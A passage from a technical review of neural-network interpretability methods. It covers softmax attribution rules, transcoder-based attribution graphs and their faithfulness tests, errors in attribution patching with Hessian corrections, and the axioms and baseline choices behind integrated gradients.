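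AttnLRP and LTP recover some of this credit through the slope of the softmax, but the slope describes only small changes and is close to zero when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. Suppose the pre-softmax scores in the same example are 7 and 0 instead of 1.1 and 0. The first token now gets 99.9% of the attention, and the output is almost 4. Setting its pre-softmax score to zero would lower the output to 2, yet AttnLRP's rule gives that score a credit of only about 0.01. The more a head's attention concentrates on one token, the less credit the rule gives to the query and key that produced that attention. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of LTP, which ignores second-order terms and so may be less faithful where components interact strongly.

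To measure how much freezing matters in a particular case, we can run the intervention twice, once with the attention weights, gates and normalisation factors held at their original values and once with them free to change. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that a frozen score cannot predict.

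## Do attribution graphs predict interventions on the original model?

The frozen formulas in the last section score tokens, attention heads and neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to use in an explanation, so attribution graphs use learned features instead. Researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate the model's MLPs, freeze everything else on one prompt, and compute how strongly each feature drives later features and the output. The resulting formula is exact for the imitation rather than for the original model.

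### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a wide network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues extended the method to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

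They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

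JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on a typical token.

Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. On test prompts where the original model was at most 80% confident, the replacement model chose the same next token 50% of the time. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each MLP on that prompt as a constant, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors. The local replacement model then has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

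### The weight of an edge

Suppose a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$. At each layer $\ell$ that it writes to, it adds $a_s d_s^\ell$ to the stream, where $d_s^\ell$ is its decoder vector for that layer. A later feature $t$ reads the stream by taking the dot product with its encoder vector $e_t$. Between them there are only frozen attention heads and the residual stream, which are linear, so we can carry $e_t$ backward through them with a matrix $J_\ell$. The weight of the edge is

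$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^\ell \cdot (J_\ell\, e_t) .$$

$J_\ell$ adds up the paths between two points, as in any frozen model, but here it includes only paths that avoid the MLPs. Edges from token embeddings and error terms have the same form but omit the activation. One backward pass gives all the edges into $t$. These edges, plus a constant from the biases, add up to $t$'s preactivation, its value before the JumpReLU.

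For example, let feature A have activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 2), and let feature B read the stream directly with encoder vector (1, 1). The dot product of the two vectors is 3, so the edge from A to B has weight 2 × 3 = 6. If B's other inputs add up to −4, its preactivation is 2. Ablating A lowers that preactivation by 6, to −4, but B's activation falls only from 2 to 0 because it can't go below 0. The edge weight therefore matches the change in B's preactivation exactly, but the effect on everything after B depends on the nonlinearity.

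### Adding up inside the replacement model

The edges into a feature add up even if the transcoder is poor, because the error terms supply whatever is missing. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. Their replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error terms. Their completeness score, which differs from completeness as this report uses the word, is more lenient and gives partial credit for each node's inputs that come from features or tokens. On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer, but their completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

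*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows that error terms can hide a transcoder's failure to match the model. It edited one fact in a model's weights but kept using the transcoder trained to imitate the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06 because the error terms absorbed most of the change.

Matching outputs is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because two different mechanisms can produce the same token. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the original's top token 98.7% of the time, and concluded that transcoder quality could not explain why certain circuits were missing from its graphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection to transcoders in general: a graph explains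 the replacement first, and the original only if the replacement is faithful. It gives more weight to interventions whose effects appear in the original's output. For example, when researchers swapped a feature for Texas with one for California, the original model named Sacramento as the capital. Predictions of such effects would tend to fail if the replacement misrepresented the original.

### Changing features in the original model

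Ameisen and colleagues ran many experiments of this kind. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one pathway for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit but kept the right tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92.

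A graph can pass these experiments fairly easily. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a group of features at once, often to a negative multiple of their original value, and check only the direction of the effect. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They keep attention frozen throughout, so the results exclude any effect of the change on where the model attends.

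Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, direct edges are "nearly forced" to pass an intervention test. If A's decoder vector overlaps with B's encoder vector, subtracting A's output must lower B's preactivation in both the original model and the replacement. The more informative test is whether B then affects C, and C affects the output, as the graph predicts.

For a more systematic test, they compute the influence of each feature on each later one. They take the absolute values of all the edge weights and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1, giving a matrix $M$. In the example above, inputs of 6 and −4 become 0.6 and 0.4. The influence matrix is $(I - M)^{-1} - I$, which adds up the strengths of all paths between two nodes. Influence therefore measures how strongly one feature affects another, but not whether the effect is positive or negative.

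On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the relative change in the activation of every later feature. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the size of the effect was 0.72. Influence on the output also predicted how much an ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities, more accurately than the direct edge to the output or the feature's activation did. The 0.72 correlation is good evidence that the graphs find many of the strong connections, but it probably overstates their accuracy on long chains because it includes direct connections, which were almost certain to pass this test.

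To compare the two models as wholes, Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and measured how the activations moved. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The error grew with every further layer. The directions of the changes gradually diverged, and their sizes in the replacement model could become completely wrong. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the MLPs better, did slightly worse on this test.

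Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in the size of predicted effects arises because the normalisation factors are frozen and can't adjust to the intervention. They conclude that predictions are reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later, so the circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

### The same test in an image generator

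In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into an image in four steps. The model has a text stream for the prompt and an image stream for patches of the image, and the two exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder for each stream in each of the first 16 layers. Each graph explains the preactivation of one target feature at one position and step.

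They built 86 graphs and took the 30 most influential features in each. They ablated these features one at a time in the original model and measured how the preactivations of the other 29 changed. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention change in response to each ablation.

| | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graphs | 51 | 35 |
| Share of target explained by features | 46% | 84% |
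| Share left in error terms | 30% | 3.5% |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Lowest and highest Spearman | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.32, 0.73 |
| Mean Pearson correlation | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The graphs for text-stream targets attribute much less to error terms, but they rank the measured effects less accurately. So a graph can account for nearly all of a feature's preactivation and still predict the effects of ablations only moderately well.

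The Pearson correlations are higher because a few strong connections dominate them, and the graphs predict the effects of those connections well. Among weaker connections with similar predicted influence, the measured effects often differed by a factor of ten or more. Two other image models had median Spearman correlations of 0.64 and 0.57 for image-stream targets. Mazur and colleagues compare their image-stream result with the 0.72 for language models, but the two tests differ too much for a close comparison.

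The graphs also suggest that changes to text features should work only early on, because the text stream's share of the attribution fell from 90% in the first step to 5% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72% of images when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two. This pattern was already known from earlier research, which found that the prompt matters mostly at the beginning.

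Mazur and colleagues tested whether a graph finds better features to change than a simpler method does. When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX tends to draw a red one. On eight such prompts, with 30 random seeds each, they suppressed a feature for red together with three others. When they chose the three from the graph, the object had the requested colour in 82% of images, against 77% when they chose the features most often active alongside red. This difference was not statistically significant, but suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 14% of images rather than 22%. Because the experiment multiplied each feature's activation by −80, it shows that the graph is useful for steering but provides little evidence about whether the edge weights are accurate for ordinary ablations.

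### Tests on language models in 2026

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) ran a similar test on language models, using features from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations instead of imitating MLPs. For graphs of 300 conversations, it changed the source feature of each of the 40 strongest edges between layers and measured the target's preactivation. The predicted sign was almost always right, with at least 95% of cases correct in every graph. The sign matters because influence scores ignore it. But strong edges are the easiest to get right, and the test doesn't cover chains of several edges.

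*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that looking only at direct edges to the output can miss important features. The paper added a concept's direction to a model's activations and tested whether the model would answer "Yes" when asked if it detected anything. Ablating the 200 transcoder features that most strongly promoted "Yes" directly had no measurable effect on detection. Ablating fewer than 200 features from another group, which the paper calls gates, reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. This fits the earlier finding that influence through all paths predicts the effects of ablations better than direct edges do.

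Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used attribution graphs to study how GPT-2 compares numbers, a mechanism earlier researchers had worked out by other means. The graphs recovered interesting structure, but they also showed signs that transcoders may split a mechanism into different parts than the ones the model uses.

### What the graphs leave out

Sometimes error terms hide the source of a behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The transcoder was trained on little text of this kind, and unusual prompts are often the ones that safety researchers most want to understand.

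Like other methods that freeze attention, these graphs omit any effect of a feature on attention patterns, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. In induction, for example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that name. Elhage and colleagues' tables could explain this, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method is a step backward in such cases. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also failed to show how the model determined which answer was correct.

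Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing each attention score to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring attribution graphs, now hosts a tool from the OpenMOSS group that traces queries and keys and replaces attention layers as well as MLPs.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when a question is about someone well known. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to explain why these features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works if a researcher already has a suitable second prompt in mind. Researchers can use Mazur and colleagues'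 graphs to explain an inactive target because the graphs decompose its preactivation, but someone still has to choose the target.

### The right output by the wrong route

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data can use a different mechanism from the model's. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one data point with three inputs equal to 1 made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that point. The feature produces the right output there, but lowering one of the three inputs changes all three of the feature's outputs, whereas it changes only one output in the original network.

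*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, describes another way cross-layer transcoders can fail. Its example is a two-layer network that computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. The transcoder instead learned a lookup table in the first layer that wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. It was right on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer in the original network, but the transcoder's circuit implies that the answer should survive.

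The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which only doubles when the feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one. Using four separate features, one for each layer, would quadruple the penalty.

The post finds signs of the same behaviour in trained language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. For Gemma 2, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, the two types led to different explanations of how the model recites a software licence. The graph from separate transcoders includes a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering with it also worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph lacks this feature and suggests pure memorisation.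 The post acknowledges that the cross-layer explanation could be correct, since the true circuit is unknown.

Ameisen and colleagues had already raised this concern. On an analogy about capitals, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven similar features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version merged this chain into its first layer. They value the shorter graph but accept that it is unfaithful if the model uses the chain. In their perturbation tests, both types predicted the direction of changes about equally accurately, so the tests do not show that separate transcoders are safer.

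The main defence of transcoders is that they have to reproduce the MLP output at every layer and over a broad range of text, which limits how much their computation can differ from the model's. Olah compares this to two sorting programs that must have identical memory after every step, and so are probably the same program. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because they can reproduce a later layer's output without going through the steps in between.

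Olah also proposes training the transcoder to match the slopes of the original MLP as well as its outputs. This removed the false feature in his example, but he doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, where neurons that serve several features blur the slopes. The post on cross-layer transcoders instead proposes penalising each layer's decoder vector separately. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to how activity was spread across layers.

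We can also build the graph from the model's own neurons, which don't have to be approximated. If we include them all, the replacement score is 1 by definition, but the graph is enormous. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only some of the neurons and compared them with transcoders at equal numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, and another did not.

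## When do gradients and integrated gradients misjudge an intervention?

A frozen formula goes wrong when an intervention changes something the formula holds fixed. Attribution patching doesn't freeze any softmax, gate or normalisation step, but uses the true slope of each. However, it computes these slopes only at the original run and treats them as constant, however far a patch moves an activation.

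### The error of a first-order estimate

Let $a$ be a component's activation, $\delta$ the change that a patch makes to it, and $M(a)$ the output we want to explain, such as the log-probability of the correct token. Taylor's theorem splits the effect of the patch into three terms:

$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta) - M(a)}_{\text{activation patching}} = \underbrace{\nabla M \cdot \delta}_{\text{attribution patching}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi}_{\text{error}} .$$

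$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. The quadratic term measures how quickly the slope changes at the start of the patch, and the remainder $\Phi$ covers everything else. If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, $|\Phi|$ is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/6$.

Halving a patch $\delta$ halves the first-order estimate, but it divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so the estimate is reliable for small patches. Researchers can't set the patch size directly, however, because $\delta$ is the difference between a component's activations on two prompts.

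For example, suppose the output is the sigmoid $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a patch moves $a$ from 4 to 0, the output falls from 0.982 to 0.5.

| Estimate | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Slope at 4 (attribution patching) | −0.071 |
| Slope and curvature at 4 | −0.207 |
| Slope and curvature in two steps, at 4 and 2 | −0.439 |
| Slope and curvature in four steps, at 4, 3, 2 and 1 | −0.479 |
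| True change | −0.482 |

The curve is almost flat at 4, so attribution patching recovers only about a seventh of the effect. The quadratic term is −0.136, 1.9 times the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio that large suggests the estimate is unreliable, but the actual error is even larger, at 5.8 times the estimate, because the curve bends more sharply further along.

For the reverse patch, from 0 to 4, attribution patching overestimates the effect instead. The slope is steepest at 0, so the predicted rise is 1.0, about twice the true rise of 0.482. The curvature at 0 is zero, so the ratio is also zero and this time does not indicate the error.

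### An early check

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between components. On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the estimates correlated fairly weakly with the results of activation patching ($R^2$ = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

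The estimates were noisy, but the slope alone doesn't show that they were too large overall. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and a least-squares line has a slope of about 0.52 whenever two sets of numbers have that correlation and equal spread. There is better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying edges, where Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from one value to the other. The output changed fastest at the start and then levelled off, like the sigmoid going from 0 to 4.

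On two of three tasks, ranking edges by these poor estimates still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a much slower search based on activation patching. Finding a circuit only requires that the important edges rank near the top.

Attribution patching fails completely if the gradient is zero. This happens when researchers measure the effect of a patch by KL divergence, which is the distance between the model's new and old output probabilities. Before any patch, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every component gets a score of zero.

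### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask where the quadratic term comes from. Suppose a neuron applies the activation function $f$ to its input $z$, and the rest of the network turns the neuron's output into the metric through a function $G$. Then $M = G(f(z))$, and its second derivative is

$$M'' = \underbrace{G'(f(z))\,f''(z)}_{\text{local}} + \underbrace{G''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2}_{\text{downstream}} .$$

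In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's own curvature, $f''$, and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Correcting the estimates with $f''$ alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that most of the error comes from the downstream network, and that earlier fixes failed because they addressed only local nonlinearities.

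For neurons, this conclusion seems too strong. The comparison leaves out the factor $G'$, without which $f''$ describes the neuron's output and not the metric. Zhang and Wang also report that in Pythia-410M the median error was 35% when they patched neurons' inputs but only 4% when they patched their outputs. Changing a neuron's input from $z$ to $z'$ has the same true effect as changing its output from $f(z)$ to $f(z')$. Only the estimate for the input change passes through the activation function, so this step probably causes most of the 35% error.

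The outputs of attention heads and the residual stream don't pass through an activation function of their own, so any error in the estimate has to come from downstream. In the residual stream of the same model, it was 45%.

### Adding the second-order term

Either way, the full Hessian contains both kinds of curvature. It is far too large to compute for a real component, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla M$, and a second differentiates $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, which gives $H\delta$. The corrected estimate is

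$$\nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top (H\delta) .$$

For larger patches, Zhang and Wang divide $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each one, as in the sigmoid table. Each step's remainder is at most proportional to $1/K^3$, so the bound on the total error over $K$ steps shrinks as $1/K^2$.

The tests covered both versions on five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, completing facts, and "Greater-Than", in which the model must continue a sentence with a year later than the one mentioned. The table below gives the average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time and uses ten points.

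| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
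| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

These improvements vary much more than the headline result, in which one-step correction reduced the median error over all attention heads by 72% to 90%. Most heads have small effects, and their errors were small before correction. In Pythia-410M, the median error fell from 4.1% to 1.1%.

On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, one-step correction more than doubled the error on the top components, while five steps removed the added error. Zhang and Wang explain that these patches are too large for the Taylor expansion. The sigmoid has the same problem if a patch moves $a$ from 2 to −4. The true change is −0.863 and the first-order estimate is −0.630, but adding the curvature term at 2 gives −2.069, which is impossible because the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1.

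With the same number of backward passes, the five-step correction and integrated gradients did not differ significantly on seven of nine tasks, and the correction was better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report that on the difficult Pythia task, the correction had an error of 18.0%, compared with 18.5% for integrated gradients with 35 points. But integrated gradients with only ten points had a lower error than both, at 17.3%.

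Both methods should approach an error of zero on facts, because the integral of a head's gradient along the path exactly equals the effect of activation patching when only that head moves. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree to within 0.1 percentage points, but both miss the measured effects by about 40%. Pythia-410M shows the same pattern, with errors of about 64%. Since two different approximations agree so closely, they have probably converged on something slightly different from what the reference runs measured. If so, more steps won't help, and some of the error listed for attribution patching in the table isn't due to curvature.

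The correction finds components that attribution patching misses. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. But across all heads, the correction hardly changed how well the estimated ranking matched the true one.

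### Deciding which estimates to distrust

Zhang and Wang call the ratio from the sigmoid example the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|} .$$

The score is better at catching bad estimates than at measuring how bad they are. On 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, its Spearman correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. Flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

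They propose to calculate the score for all components and correct only those with high scores. On one GPT-2 task, this captured 97% of the benefit of correcting everything, with 28% of the reported computation. However, the numerator of the score already contains the correction, so anyone who has calculated $\tilde R$ can add the missing term with negligible extra computation. Flagging high-scoring components therefore saves computation only if the next step is more computationally intensive than this correction.

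If the aim is to find the effect of patching each component separately, activation patching takes less compute than either multi-step correction or integrated gradients run on one head at a time, and it has no approximation error. Correcting one head in five steps takes five forward passes and ten backward passes, while patching it takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients with ten points needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt to cover Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching all the heads would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

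One-step correction avoids this problem if a single Hessian-vector product works for all components, which Zhang and Wang give as the reason it takes little compute on large models. But for component $i$, that product contains $\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which mixes the component's own curvature with its interactions with every other component. In later work, they gave each component's change a random sign, which removes the interactions on average but adds some noise.

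Zhang, Zheng and Wang (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026) found that on one prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. To correct the estimates, they measured a small, representative sample of components exactly by patching them, took the median error, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They used their remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

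On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. It also had lower errors than the Hessian corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested. The sample has to be representative, because the error rose in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues instead took the shift from the components with the largest estimates.

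A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. For average effects over many factual prompts, a correction learned from other prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error. On the indirect-object task, the same procedure increased the error in the averages for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had measured components mostly on prompts where the estimates were large. Learned corrections therefore need to be checked against some new measurements.

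### Two robots and a bracket counter

Attribution patching can work very well on one model and be useless on a similar one. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right". They then restored the original activations one layer at a time in the part of the model that generates movements, and measured the error in the predicted movement.

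| Model | Pearson correlation with activation patching | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The worst estimates for π0.5 involved changes of direction. In four layers, restoring the original activation lowered the movement error by 0.05 to 0.35, while attribution patching predicted almost no change or a slight increase. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that these changes cross a threshold or a flat region that the gradient doesn't capture. But leaving them out raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.25 and the Pearson correlation to 0.10, so they aren't the only problem with the π0.5 estimates. The two models differ in several ways, including how language reaches the movement generator, and the experiment can't show which difference matters.

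The choice of metric can also make gradients uninformative. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five copies of a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to keep track of nested brackets. In each copy, attribution patching estimated how replacing each of ten components with its average would change the loss. The correlations between the estimated and measured changes were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. With only ten components per copy, the exact values are unreliable, but all five are far below the 0.99 McCann had set as the target.

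McCann attributes the problem to convergence, because once training has nearly minimised the loss, the gradient is small and mostly noise. For a model that predicts its answers with a softmax, the slope of the usual loss with respect to the correct answer's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. If $p$ is 0.999, the slope is only −0.001, even if an ablation would do a lot of damage. KL divergence fails in nearly the same way. Measuring a logit difference instead would avoid this particular cause.

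Language models are rarely that certain about ordinary text, yet when McCann ablated the six layers of Pythia-70m one at a time, the correlation was only 0.05 and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. Replacing a whole layer's output is a large change, which may explain the failure. The test covered only six layers and eight short pieces of text, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

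Integrated gradients with 32 points gave correlations of 0.98 on Pythia and above 0.9995 on the bracket models. McCann recommends the method as the default for trained models, but points out that the match is a mathematical identity, so a high correlation shows that the integral is accurate, not that anyone has understood the model.

### What integrated gradients repairs

If only one component moves, integrated gradients gives the exact effect of the change, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference in output between its ends. This holds even though the sigmoid is flat at 4. Averaging the slopes at 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and multiplying by −4 gives −0.483, close to the true −0.482. This takes four gradients, while the four-step Hessian correction in the table takes eight backward passes and gives −0.479.

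Integrated gradients is worth the computation when many inputs change together, because one set of gradients can then score every pixel in an image. But the method then has to divide the interactions between inputs among their scores, so an input's score may not match the effect of removing that input alone.

### The axioms, and whether they single it out

Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients on the basis of axioms because they distrusted experiments. Every test they could think of mixed up three possible sources of a strange result: unnatural inputs, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method. Their argument starts from two requirements:

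- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this wherever the function has become flat.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function must give the same scores. Gradients pass because of the chain rule. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail because their scores can depend on a network's intermediate steps.

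They add completeness, linearity in the model, and a score of zero for any input that the function ignores. Integrated gradients satisfies all of these, and so does any "path method", which follows some path $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{score}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues choose among paths by symmetry, which requires that inputs that play the same role and have the same values get the same score. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), a path that raises $x_1$ first gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, while the straight line gives each input 0.5. They prove that every path other than the straight line gives different scores to two equal inputs of some symmetric function.

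The claim that only path methods satisfy the other axioms has a gap. Integrated gradients is a version of Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also notes, and the theorem supporting the claim comes from economics. The theorem assumes that a project's cost never falls when someone demands more and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that neural network outputs can fall as well as rise, so the theorem doesn't apply.

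Their counterexample is a path that doubles back. On $x_1 x_2$, for instance, a path can go from (0, 0) through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) back to (0, 0), then through (0, 1) to (1, 1). The scores are 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. They add up to 1 as required, but raising $x_2$ never lowers this function for inputs between 0 and 1, so a negative score for $x_2$ makes no sense.

Lundstrom and colleagues fix the theorem by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the function never decreases as inputs move from the baseline to their actual values. For smooth functions, and under certain conditions for networks with ReLUs, the only methods that satisfy all the axioms are those that average over paths on which no input reverses direction.

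Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value, which is an average over such paths, also satisfies their axioms. They prefer the straight line because it is simpler and requires less computation. Even a proof that only integrated gradients satisfies the axioms wouldn't show that it predicts the effects of single removals.

### Baseline, path and number of steps

Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to an input feature that equals its baseline, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. With a black baseline, the black feathers in a photograph of a blackbird score zero, even if the model used them to recognise the bird. Averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline avoids this, as does averaging over many training images used as baselines, but each version compares the photograph with something different.

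Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal at all. They warn that a near-zero output is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. The attributions would then reflect the alterations as well as the elephant. For text they use vectors of zeros, which don't correspond to any word but work well in practice, perhaps because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

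The points along the path can also be unlike anything the model has seen. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which is fairly normal, but the midpoint between two word vectors may not resemble any word. Unusual points can't affect the total when only one component moves, because the total depends only on the two ends of the path, but when many inputs move together, the slopes at those points determine how the total is divided among them. Lundstrom and colleagues describe several proposed remedies, including a path that gradually removes blur from an image and one that avoids noisy gradients, but changing the path also changes which intervention the scores can predict.

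Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLUs or maximum operations, a tiny change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the attribution. An extreme case is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where the smaller input gets all the credit. Moving from (1, 1.001) to (1.001, 1) shifts all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$, although the output stays the same.

The number of steps is easier to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues found that their usual number keeps the error within 5%, although a highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and using more steps if they don't. This check catches most bad approximations, but it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel in the sum.

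### The softmax and three fixes

Gradients can underestimate the effect of masking several tokens together because the softmax redistributes attention. Suppose a head gives 49.5% of its attention to each of two tokens with a value of 4 and 1% to a token with a value of 0, so that it outputs 3.96. If we mask the first token, nearly all of its attention shifts to the second, and the output falls only to 3.92. Masking both lowers it to 0. The gradient for either token's attention score is close to zero, which is right for a small change to that token alone but misleading about the effect of masking both.

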